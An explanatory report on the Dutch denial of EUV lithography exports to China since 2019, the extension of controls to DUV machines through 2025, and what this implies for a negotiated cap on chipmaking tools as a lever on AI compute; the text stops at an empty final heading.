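# The denial of EUV lithography machines to China since 2019 and what it shows about a negotiated cap

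## Why one Dutch machine limits advanced chipmaking

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chip patterns with light of 13.5 nanometres (nm) wavelength. Makers of the most advanced chips rely on it, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has not licensed any EUV exports to China, and ASML has shipped no EUV machines there. Chinese chipmakers have had to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nm or longer, and since 2023 the Netherlands has also restricted exports of the more advanced DUV machines.

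The denial also bears on the control of artificial intelligence. AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips, which are made with a small number of EUV machines. States that wanted to limit how fast the chip supply grows could therefore try to agree on a cap on EUV deliveries. No such agreement exists. The Chinese case shows what a limit on these machines does in practice, though it differs greatly from a negotiated cap because one side imposed it on the other.

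### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, the chipmaker deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, exposes the resist to a pattern of light, develops it, and etches away the parts of the film the resist no longer covers. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report.

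The scanner performs the exposure. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the machine as essentially a projector. Light picks up the pattern from a master copy called the mask, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.

How fine that image can be follows from a short formula, which ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* sets out:

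smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, and engineers have spent decades lowering it towards its physical limit of 0.25.

The best DUV machines are called immersion machines because a film of water lies between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture, which could not otherwise exceed 1, to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With k1 at its limit of 0.25, the smallest feature is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. For a standard EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.33, it is 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 10 nm. Production falls somewhat short of that limit. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 13 nm for these machines, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32. EUV's whole gain over immersion comes from its wavelength,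 which is about fourteen times shorter and more than makes up for an aperture about four times smaller. A newer EUV model raises the aperture to 0.55 and prints features of 8 nm.

The short wavelength also makes the machine very hard to build. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine has to direct it with mirrors instead of lenses, in a vacuum. Each mirror has more than 100 layers of material and is so smooth that, by ASML's comparison, if it were the size of Germany, its tallest mountain would be a millimetre high. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The paper puts the price of a machine at $150 million to $400 million.

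### Multi-patterning, nodes and yield

A chipmaker with only DUV machines can still get below 36 nm by multi-patterning, which splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints them one after another. The lines of the second exposure fall into the gaps left by the first. Each exposure stays within the limit given by the formula, but the combined pattern is finer than any single exposure allows. With EUV, the chipmaker can often print a layer in one exposure, which saves masks and process steps.

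Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a node. Nodes have names such as 7 nm and 5 nm, but the number no longer measures any particular length. For example, the machines that print the critical layers of "3 nm" chips have a resolution of 13 nm. TSMC of Taiwan, the leading contract chipmaker, began making 7 nm chips in 2018, used EUV for commercial 5 nm production in 2020 and now makes 2 nm chips, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

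DUV machines can reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. The AI Futures Project judges that China cannot "effectively pursue" finer nodes without EUV. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, is developing a 5 nm process on DUV machines. This is physically possible, but the extra exposures take up scanner time and lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

Every exposure is another chance to misalign or spoil a layer, and DUV needs more exposures than EUV to make an advanced chip. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, by the American Enterprise Institute's count. About a dozen of its layers are fine enough to need two, three or four DUV exposures where EUV needs one. If each of these exposures ruined one chip in a hundred, 12 EUV exposures would leave 89% of the chips working, while 48 DUV exposures, or four per layer, would leave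 62%. Real defects are less regular than this, and chipmakers can correct some errors as they go.

All of this matters greatly for AI chips. Each new node packs more and smaller transistors into a chip and makes it faster and more energy-efficient, and the processors that train and run large AI models can put nearly all of those transistors to work in parallel. A data centre has a fixed supply of power, so chips that do more work per watt allow it to do more computing. These processors are also physically large, so a single defect wastes more silicon. ASML reports that makers of DRAM, the working memory that AI systems need in great quantity, are also adopting EUV for more of their chips' layers.

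Fedasiuk and Torres describe Chinese firms making AI chips at 7 nm without EUV, so their statement that modern AI chips require it is a little too strong. It is safer to say that EUV determines how many working chips a factory gets for its money, and how far beyond 7 nm the factory can go before the cost becomes prohibitive.

### Why only ASML makes the machine

Canon and Nikon of Japan still compete with ASML in DUV machines, but both dropped out of EUV. The AI Futures Project attributes this to the difficulty of turning the physics into a machine that prints wafers reliably, in volume, and at a profit for both its maker and its buyers. By the project's account, commercial EUV development took 23 years, from the formation of an industry consortium called EUV LLC in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. It could sustain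 the effort partly because its customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung bought stakes in the company to keep the work going.

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. About 900 suppliers make parts and modules for ASML's products, and suppliers account for roughly 80% of the bill of materials. The often-quoted figure of 5,100 suppliers also includes about 4,200 firms that, by ASML's own breakdown, supply things that do not go into its products. Many parts come from a single source because they are so specialised that a second supplier would not be economical.

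ASML has bound the most important of these firms to itself:

- Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, is the only supplier of the mirrors and other optics, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML owns 24.9% of it.
- Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources, has belonged to ASML since 2013.
- Trumpf, another German firm, makes the lasers. Like other core suppliers, it may not sell EUV components to anyone else, because ASML's contracts forbid it.

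The AI Futures Project describes most of these ties. As a result of them, even a newcomer with unlimited money could not just order the parts and assemble a machine. It would have to recreate the suppliers, each of which led its field before EUV began. ASML depends on these suppliers too. It warns shareholders that if Zeiss stopped supplying optics for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". heise online's *Lithography systems*, a German news report from 2026, attributes ASML's slow growth in output largely to its reliance on Zeiss and Trumpf. In 2025 ASML sold 327 lithography machines, counting both EUV and DUV.

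So the world's supply of EUV machines passes through one company, in small and countable numbers, and that company needs permission to export them.

### Who decides on an export

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a listed item to a given customer. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on sensitive goods, agree on a common list of items, but each member decides for itself whom to license. The European Union then writes that list into its law on dual-use items, which are goods with both civil and military uses. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls and those of several other international regimes.

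The lithography entry in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) covers scanners with a light source wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes every EUV machine. It also covers scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less, as calculated by the formula above with the k factor fixed at 0.35. For the best immersion machine, this gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nm, just outside the limit. This is why EUV machines needed a licence and immersion DUV machines did not, until the Dutch government made its own rule for them in 2023.

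EU law allows such national additions on grounds of public security, as EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* explains. Governments have had more reason to make them lately. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar list since 2022.

Licensing decisions are also national. An exporter applies in the EU state where it is established, which for ASML is the Netherlands. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *How can I obtain an export licence for strategic goods*, the application goes to a customs office, the CDIU, which handles exports to NATO members and a few other friendly states. It passes applications for other destinations, including China, to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whose minister is responsible for export control policy. The ministry can consult the intelligence services. The exporter must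 attach a signed statement in which the buyer promises purely civil use, and officials assess the risk that the promise is false. Dutch policy puts security interests above economic ones, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Control policy for strategic goods and services*. A company that is refused a licence can lodge an objection.

An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user for at most two years, so a government can stop a trade by letting a licence run out. The law need not mention China or any number of machines. Legally, the Netherlands requires a licence to export EUV machines and has not granted the licence for China, though Fedasiuk and Torres, like many others, call this a "ban".

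Dutch permission to export EUV machines is necessary but not always enough. ASML states that the machines also need licences under US law, and American claims over Dutch-built machines caused friction. Sanne van der Lugt's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024) treats the affair as coercion of an ally.

### De facto and negotiated caps

The result is a de facto cap, a limit created by refusing exports, without an agreed number or the limited party's consent. The limit for China was zero, while ASML's other customers could order as many EUV machines as the company could build. Customers in Taiwan and South Korea alone brought in half of ASML's sales in 2025. The cap applied to machines and did not limit what Chinese firms might make with other equipment.

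A negotiated cap is a limit on deliveries that the affected states have agreed to and can check. The limit could be well above zero, and it could bind several buyers at once, including the states that now block deliveries to China.

The main dates are these:

- 2018: the Netherlands licenses an EUV export to China.
- 2019: the licence lapses.
- 2023: Dutch and US controls reach immersion DUV machines.
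- 2024: both governments tighten those controls.
- 2025: the EU takes Dutch controls into its common list.
- 2026: members of the US Congress propose the MATCH Act, which would press allies to go further.

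## How the first EUV licence lapsed, 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 a Chinese chipmaker ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and later reporting established that the Dutch government licensed the export that year. The licence expired on 30 June 2019, before ASML had delivered the machine, and the company's application for a new licence was still pending long past the usual deadline. Most public knowledge of the American role comes from *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (2020), a Reuters report by Alper, Sterling and Nellis that relies mainly on unnamed sources.

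### The order and the licence

News of the order came out within weeks. DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018), drawing on the Nikkei Asian Review and a Dutch financial daily, identified SMIC as the buyer and put the price at $120 million. Later reports put it as high as $150 million. ASML does not name its customers, but SMIC more or less confirmed the order in November 2019, when it told a Shanghai newspaper that the delivery was still at the "paperwork" stage, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*.

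SMIC ordered one EUV machine shortly after Washington had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, from American technology. TSMC had ordered eight, Samsung six and Intel three. Even one would have been a large expense for SMIC, which made a profit of only $134 million in 2018. The Nikkei Asian Review's *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire* (2019) casts doubt on whether SMIC could have paid for the machine and its service contracts without state backing.

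Two sources told Reuters that the Dutch government granted the licence. In 2019 ASML referred to a request for "renewal/extension" of its licence for EUV exports to China, which also suggests that one had been granted. So in 2018 Dutch officials had reviewed the export of this machine to a Chinese buyer and approved it.

The delivery date then slipped. In May 2018 CDRinfo, summarising Nikkei, reported that the machine was expected to reach SMIC by early 2019. By November 2019 Nikkei's sources described a plan to deliver it at the end of 2019 and finish installation by mid-2020. Neither report explains the change. ASML would have delivered while the licence was still valid under the first schedule, but the later date meant it needed another decision from the ministry, which gave American officials a chance to lobby against the delivery.

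### Why Washington had to persuade

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The obvious tool was the de minimis rule, under which the United States claims control over a foreign product once its American content passes a set share of its value, which was 25% for most high-tech goods going to China. In April 2020, the Dutch trade minister, Sigrid Kaag, told parliament that the calculation counts the value of those American parts that are themselves under US control (Kaag 2020, *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma*). She added that the American rules were too broad and complex for her to say which products needed a US licence.

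For a machine priced at $150 million, the 25% threshold comes to $37.5 million of controlled American parts. Two sources told Reuters that the US Department of Commerce had audited ASML's EUV machine, and one of them said it fell short of the threshold. The department has not published the audit, so outsiders cannot tell how close the result was. Nikkei's source said one-fifth of the components were made at ASML's plant in Connecticut. That figure is close to 25%, but it is a poor check on the audit. It counts components and may not reflect their value, it appears to leave out the light sources from ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer, and it includes parts that may not be subject to US controls.

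The United States therefore had no legal power to stop the sale in 2018 and 2019, as van Gerven also concluded in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*. Only the Dutch government could stop it. The United States could change its rules, and by November 2019 the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold for some cases. Washington later claimed jurisdiction over Dutch-built machines, starting with DUV.

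### The campaign, in order

The Americans held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Defence Department staff met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks. Two sources said meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited The Hague on 3 June 2019. Three sources told Reuters that he urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. In public Pompeo said only that allies should not do anything to "endanger our shared security interest", and did not mention chip equipment. ASML applied for a new licence that month, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020). The old licence expired unused on 30 June.

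Rutte visited the White House on 18 July. Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with the Dutch delegation, and Rutte received a classified intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology. Reuters could not establish whether President Trump brought up the sale. The ministry normally decides on a renewal within eight weeks, which would have been by about 25 August. Reuters found no new licence from that period in the ministry's public database.

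The licence had expired 18 days before Rutte received the report, but later accounts confuse the order of events. A trade-press summary, *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), puts the White House meeting in July 2018, which would make it look like the cause of the expiry a year later. Van der Lugt writes that the Americans convinced Rutte before the expiry date, whereas Reuters places the Dutch decision shortly after the White House visit. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) attributes the halt to "U.S. rules imposed in 2019", but no US rule covered the sale.

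ASML's licence expired on 30 June without the Dutch government having to decide anything. The Dutch decision, if there was a single one, was about whether to renew the licence, so the July meeting could still influence it.

### Out in the open

The affair became public on 6 November 2019, when Nikkei reported that the delivery was on hold. One of its sources said that ASML had chosen to hold the machine back to avoid upsetting the Americans. ASML denied this. "ASML just follows the law," a spokeswoman said, adding that the company had applied for the licence it needed and could not ship without it. ASML was right that it could not legally ship, since its licence had expired four months earlier, but that does not settle whether it would have wanted to ship if it could.

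Reuters published its account of the lobbying on 6 January 2020, and within two weeks the Chinese and American ambassadors in The Hague had both spoken to the Dutch financial daily Het Financieele Dagblad. China's ambassador, Xu Hong, complained that the Netherlands was politicising trade under American pressure and warned that relations would suffer if this continued. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, then confirmed the pressure on the record. According to DutchNews' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020), he said that Washington had made its view "very clear to the Dutch" and that such technology "does not belong in certain places". Hoekstra's statement is the firmest evidence of the lobbying because it does not depend on anonymous sources.

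The Dutch government would not discuss the case. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Irene Gerritsen, told Reuters that the Netherlands had sovereign discretion over licences for dual-use technology, and later added that it weighed both economic and security interests. Bas Knoop reported in Het Financieele Dagblad that nearly every party in parliament agreed that the Netherlands decides for itself who gets an export licence. Arne Weverling, an MP from Rutte's party, said that the minister did not need ambassadors to make that decision. Kees Verhoeven, from another governing party, was less confident and compared the country to a ping-pong ball. He wanted the government to agree on a position with Germany and France, so that Dutch trade policy would not depend on which great power was applying pressure.

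A group of about ten civil servants handled the file at the ministry. Leiden University's *Rob de Wijk discusses the Dutch situation in the geopolitical fight* (2020), which summarises a Dutch newspaper article, reports that the intelligence services, other ministries, ASML and the two embassies were all pressing them. De Wijk, a professor of international relations, advised the government to do nothing for the moment, arguing that any decision would mean a quarrel with either the United States or China and that the politics in Washington might change. What happened was quite close to what he advised, whether or not anyone in the ministry took his advice.

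### A denial without a ban

The Netherlands could stop the export without a new law because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar and EU lists and so needed a licence. The Dutch government's *Dutch Arms Export Policy in 2018* (2019) counts 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement that year, including the United States and Russia. China does not take part, so it had no say in the list that required a licence for its order.

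Listing a product for export control requires a government to assess each export, but doesn't determine whether it will approve the sale. The same entry was in force when the Dutch approved the sale in 2018 and when they did not approve it in 2019. According to the Dutch government's *Het Nederlandse wapenexportbeleid in 2020*, officials assess the risk that dual-use goods will be put to an undesirable end use by considering the nature of the goods, the plausibility of the stated use, the end user and the destination. These criteria leave a lot of room for judgement, so two assessments of the same machine can reach different conclusions without any change in the rules.

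In other cases the Dutch government did announce its restrictions. In November 2018 it extended a "presumption of denial" for military goods to all branches of the Saudi, Emirati and Egyptian forces. It cited the war in Yemen and made an exception for goods that would demonstrably not be used there. In October 2019, after Turkey's operation in northern Syria, it said it would put all new applications for military exports to Turkey on hold until further notice. These rules covered arms and dual-use goods with military users, so the comparison is imperfect, but they show that the government could publish a restrictive policy, even one of leaving applications unanswered, when it wanted to.

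The ministry published no text banning the export of EUV machines to China and gave no official reason for withholding the licence. SMIC could not offer to meet a condition, such as inspections or a promise about customers, because nobody had stated one. The ministry set no end date at which the parties would have to talk again, and no numerical limit. The limit is zero in practice only because the ministry has not granted any licences, and it could license one machine or twenty without repealing anything.

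Letting the licence lapse allowed the Dutch government to avoid an open confrontation with Beijing, act without needing a majority in parliament, and reverse course quietly. But nobody outside the government could say what the policy was or hold the government to it. A negotiated cap could not work this way, because the parties would have to know what they had agreed to.

EUV machines still fall under the general EU list, and the ministry still judges their export case by case. The later Dutch order on chipmaking equipment did not change this because it applies only to items outside the existing EU entries, as the annex in Staatscourant's *Bijlage behorende bij de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) shows.

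### Did the ministry ever refuse?

There is no public evidence that the Netherlands formally refused the licence, and there is good evidence that it did not do so in the first sixteen months. Many accounts nevertheless describe the licence as "refused" or "blocked".

ASML said in November 2019, and again in January 2020, that it was waiting for an answer. Parliament's trade committee asked about the application's status in September 2020, and the minister replied on 27 October (Kaag, 2020, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*). She wrote that the cabinet never gives information about pending applications. She made a single exception for this one because it was so important, and left a confidential annex for MPs to read. Her wording implies that the application was still open, more than a year after the eight-week term had run out.

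The refusal statistics also suggest that the Netherlands did not formally refuse the EUV licence. In 2019 it turned down 21 applications for dual-use exports, worth €5.7 million in all, according to the Dutch government's *Dutch arms export policy in 2019* (2021). A single EUV machine cost about €120 million, so an application for one cannot have been among them. The figures for 2020 are slightly less conclusive. The Dutch government's *Dutch arms export policy in 2020* (2021) again counts 21 refusals, with a known value of €6.5 million, but one of them has no stated value. It concerned a "global" licence, which covers many shipments to several destinations and relies on the exporter to screen them. That refusal could have been for an EUV machine, but a global licence would be an odd form for one sensitive machine, and Kaag's letter means that a refusal could only have come in the last nine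 weeks of the year.

Little public information exists about EUV licensing after 2020. Every month the Dutch government publishes the licences it has granted, but it gives no details of refusals, because these could reveal what Dutch intelligence knows about attempts to acquire technology. In 2022 an MP asked about American requests for a DUV ban on top of the "existing export ban" on EUV. The government cited the confidentiality of the talks and neither confirmed nor corrected the phrase. Ministers were still declining to discuss individual companies in July 2026.

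Leaving an export licence application unanswered stops the machine as well as a refusal does, but has different consequences. When the Dutch authorities refuse a dual-use application, they enter the refusal in an EU database, and any other member state with a similar application must then consult them. The exporter can also lodge an objection, which would force the ministry to defend its reasons. An open application triggers neither process and leaves the government free to approve it later. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has in effect refused or is still deciding. In November 2019 Nikkei could still take ASML's talk of a "delay" as a sign that the machine might ship.

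### How far the decision was unilateral

Legally, the decision was the Netherlands' alone. No treaty required it to withhold the licence, no American rule bound ASML, and no other EU state had a vote. The government still holds this position. In Sjoerdsma (2026), *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, the current trade minister told parliament that each country ultimately decides its own policy, and agreed with an MP that unproven allegations or foreign pressure must not steer Dutch export controls.

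Without the American campaign, the Dutch would probably have renewed the licence as a matter of routine. They had approved the export in 2018, and the machine, the customer and the list entry stayed the same while the United States spent months arguing against the sale at increasingly senior levels. Reuters wrote that the pressure "appears to have worked", and its caution is fair because the Dutch may have had worries of their own by then. Their 2020 export report warns that Western countries risk falling behind in key technologies, and ties technology to national security. The ministry never gave its reasons, so nobody can say how much weight each consideration had.

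Van der Lugt goes further and calls this coercion, a stronger word than the public evidence for 2018 and 2019 supports. Reuters describes meetings, appeals to shared security and an intelligence report, and mentions no threat. The United States did have some leverage. American customers brought in about 16% of ASML's system sales, the company had factories in the United States, and Knoop noted that Washington could hurt it economically if the Dutch approved the export. Dutch officials hardly needed to be told this, but knowing what a powerful ally could do is different from receiving an ultimatum.

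"Unilateral" therefore describes Dutch relations with China better than Dutch relations with the United States. The Dutch and US governments discussed at length whether China should have the machine. China had no part in setting the terms and could only object through its ambassador.

Whatever understanding the two allies had gave Washington little security either. The Dutch may have made promises in private, but they had published no commitment to keep withholding the licence. According to van der Lugt, the Americans doubted that the Dutch would withhold it forever, and began looking for ways to gain more control of their own over exports of advanced lithography.

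## How the controls were extended to DUV machines

Until September 2023 ASML could sell its best immersion DUV machines to Chinese chipmakers without a Dutch export licence. The American and Dutch governments closed this gap in stages between October 2022 and September 2024, and in 2025 the Dutch extended the controls to measuring tools and upgrades. Each stage took months to negotiate and draft, and Chinese firms used the time to buy machines.

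### Why the older lists missed immersion machines

The EU list did not cover immersion machines because its resolution formula set the K factor at 0.35, which gave the best of them a resolution of 50 nm, just above the 45 nm threshold. They would have needed a numerical aperture of 1.50 instead of 1.35 to reach 45 nm. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, which contains a distributor's copy of the older American list, shows that it used the same threshold and K.

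The Dutch order of 2023 kept the formula and the 45 nm threshold but set K at 0.25, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the text in the Dutch government gazette. The lower factor puts the threshold neatly between immersion machines and "dry" DUV machines, which have air between lens and wafer:

| Machine (193 nm light) | Result with K = 0.35 | Result with K = 0.25 |
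|---|---|---|
| Dry, at the theoretical maximum aperture of 1 | 68 nm | 48 nm |
| Immersion, aperture 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |

The machines themselves had not changed. Neither value of K allows for multi-patterning, on which Chinese chipmakers rely.

The Dutch order's second test is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. Overlay matters for multi-patterning because a machine with poor overlay spoils more chips when it prints a layer in several exposures. Under the 2023 order, an immersion machine needed a licence only if its overlay was 1.50 nm or better. One of ASML's most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2100i, achieves 1.3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

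### The American rules of October 2022

The US government had first restricted particular customers. In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to send American items to. The terms were mild, since officials would refuse licences by default only for equipment "uniquely required" for 10 nm chips and finer, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of sales to China by the House Select Committee on the CCP. One equipment maker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and the US government approved 110 of them.

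On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued rules for China as a whole. It did so on national security grounds under its Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which revised these rules a year later, describes what they covered. Licences were now necessary for:

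- certain chipmaking tools going anywhere in China;
- items under US jurisdiction going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, or to firms developing chipmaking tools there;
- support that "US persons" gave to advanced chip factories, such as servicing their machines.

For logic chips, which include AI processors, "advanced" meant 16 or 14 nm and below.

These rules applied to Americans who worked for ASML, but they did not require a licence for an immersion machine shipped from the Netherlands. The bureau wrote a special rule for such machines a year later, which suggests that their American content was below the usual 25% threshold.

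Many companies and groups objected that the United States had acted alone and that foreign equipment outside its jurisdiction would undercut the controls. The bureau replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington. According to the American Enterprise Institute, they reportedly agreed informally to restrict sales of lithography tools above certain performance thresholds to China. Each government still had to create a licence requirement under its own law. The three governments have not published the details of the agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether the later national rules carry out everything they agreed.

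### The Dutch order of 2023

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the new controls to parliament on 8 March 2023. Her letter, the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), said they would cover the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some equipment for depositing materials on wafers. She called the choice "surgical". She mentioned talks with "international partners" but named neither the United States nor China.

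The letter said that Dutch export controls on chip technology should keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last aim is at least partly economic, but EU law lets a member state add goods to its own control list only for reasons of public security or human rights. The order that followed relies on public security. Its explanatory note argues that advanced chips can contribute to sophisticated weapons and that the government therefore needs to check the buyer and the intended use beforehand.

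Schreinemacher would have preferred a control under the Wassenaar Arrangement and planned to propose one. But its members decide by consensus, and she thought Russia might block it, so she chose a national control under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation. Other EU states could adopt the Dutch control for their own exporters under a new provision that no state had yet used. She doubted that many would, because few of them had such equipment to export.

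ASML did not yet know exactly which machines the government meant. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published the same day, ASML correctly interpreted "most advanced" as the NXT:2000i and later models. The minister signed the order on 23 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

The order forbids the export of listed equipment to any destination outside the EU without a licence, and does not mention China. It also covers specially designed parts, and the software and technology needed to develop, produce or use the equipment. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

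The requirement did not stop all sales to China in its first four months, because ASML held a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of this licence, affecting "a small number of customers in China" (ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024)). The order lets the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, but ASML did not say what reason the minister gave. Chinese orders for the two models fell to zero in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. As with EUV, the law required a licence, and the government then stopped the trade through its licensing decisions.

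### How Washington claimed the 1970i and 1980i

The 2023 order left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. They met its resolution criterion, but their overlay was not precise enough. Chinese factories could still use them to make 7 nm chips, though with lower yields.

Effective 17 November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security lowered the de minimis threshold from 25% to zero for the class of machine that the Dutch had left out of their controls. Any controlled American content was now enough to bring such a machine under US jurisdiction.

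The zero threshold is in section 734.4(a)(3) of the American regulations, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It applies only if the machine will be used to develop or produce a specified kind of advanced chip, and it exempts machines exported from a country that has them on its own export control list.

In early 2024, ASML could sell an NXT:1980i machine to a Chinese factory that made only 28 nm chips without a Dutch or American licence, provided the buyer was not otherwise restricted. To sell the same model for SMIC's 7 nm production lines, ASML needed an American licence, even though it built the machine in the Netherlands and Dutch law did not restrict the sale.

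On 7 September 2024, the Dutch government added immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm to its national list (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024). These are the 1970i and 1980i models, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*. The government again used public security as the legal ground. The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards.

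Because the machines were now on a Dutch control list, the American exception applied, and the Dutch government again made the licensing decisions. Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, did not mention this when she announced the change. She cited security risks from technological advances and "the current geopolitical context", according to the government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

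The Dutch requirement was broader than the American one it replaced, because ASML now needed a licence to sell a 1980i to any customer outside the EU, including factories that made only older chips. But the American exception applies once the Netherlands lists the machine as controlled, even if the Dutch then approve a particular sale. Washington had given the Dutch a reason to introduce their own control, and in return for that control it gave up this legal basis for overruling their decisions.

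Since September 2024, the licence requirement for the older immersion machines has covered all Chinese buyers. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes the machines as restricted only for certain Chinese firms, which is out of date as an account of the requirement. It may still describe the results, because the Dutch government assesses each application separately and says that the measure "is not an export ban". If it refused licences for advanced factories and granted them for others, the pattern of sales would be much the same as under the earlier American rule.

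### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can also claim jurisdiction over foreign machines under the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers certain foreign goods made with specified American technology or software, whatever share of their parts is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists this rule and the de minimis rule as separate grounds for jurisdiction.

In December 2024 the bureau extended this rule to more chipmaking equipment, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The extension covered tools made in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including those made by subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP explains that the bureau exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Both had introduced similar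 countrywide controls after American diplomacy.

The exemption depends on where the equipment comes from. A scanner that ASML exports from the Netherlands is exempt, but a tool that an ASML subsidiary makes in a country outside the exempted group may not be. Most of ASML's exports to China therefore need no American approval, even when the buyer is on the Entity List, while American toolmakers need approval to sell to the same buyers. The committee objects to this difference and reports that ASML had $2.98 billion in sales in 2024 to Chinese companies already on US restriction lists.

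Washington could withdraw the exemption. The committee argues that the rule could legally cover any foreign chipmaking tool, because all such tools contain chips made with American technology. It recommends using this power if the allies do not match American controls. The American Enterprise Institute recommends this only as a last resort, after diplomacy has failed. It cites the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in California as one basis for American jurisdiction. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would increase the pressure on allies. The current Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that the bill went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

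### Measuring tools, upgrades and the EU list

The Netherlands extended its order again from 1 April 2025, on the same public security ground. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added several kinds of equipment and software that help a factory get more out of its scanners:

- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers;
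- systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, if they have certain other features;
- equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled immersion machine by at least 1%;
- software that optimises the masks for DUV lithography.

All of these are useful for multi-patterning. A factory that prints one layer in four exposures has to measure the alignment of each exposure, and the extra exposures make every gain in scanner speed more valuable. The control on upgrades also affects machines that ASML sold years earlier, which the government could no longer stop at the border. The American Enterprise Institute dates the Dutch controls on measuring and inspection equipment to September 2024, but according to the gazette they began in April 2025.

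On 15 November 2025, part of the Dutch list became EU law. The European Commission had added the more precise immersion machines, those with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, to the common EU list. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) removed them from the national order so that the two lists would not overlap. Existing licences remained valid, and customs replaced them with licences under the EU regulation.

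Little changed for ASML in practice. The NXT:2000i and later models still needed a licence, and Dutch officials still decided whether to grant it. But the requirement now applied in every EU state and no longer depended on an order that one Dutch minister could amend. The older 1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch national list, as did the upgrades and measuring tools, so the Netherlands can still change the rules for these on its own.

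### What Chinese buyers did in the meantime

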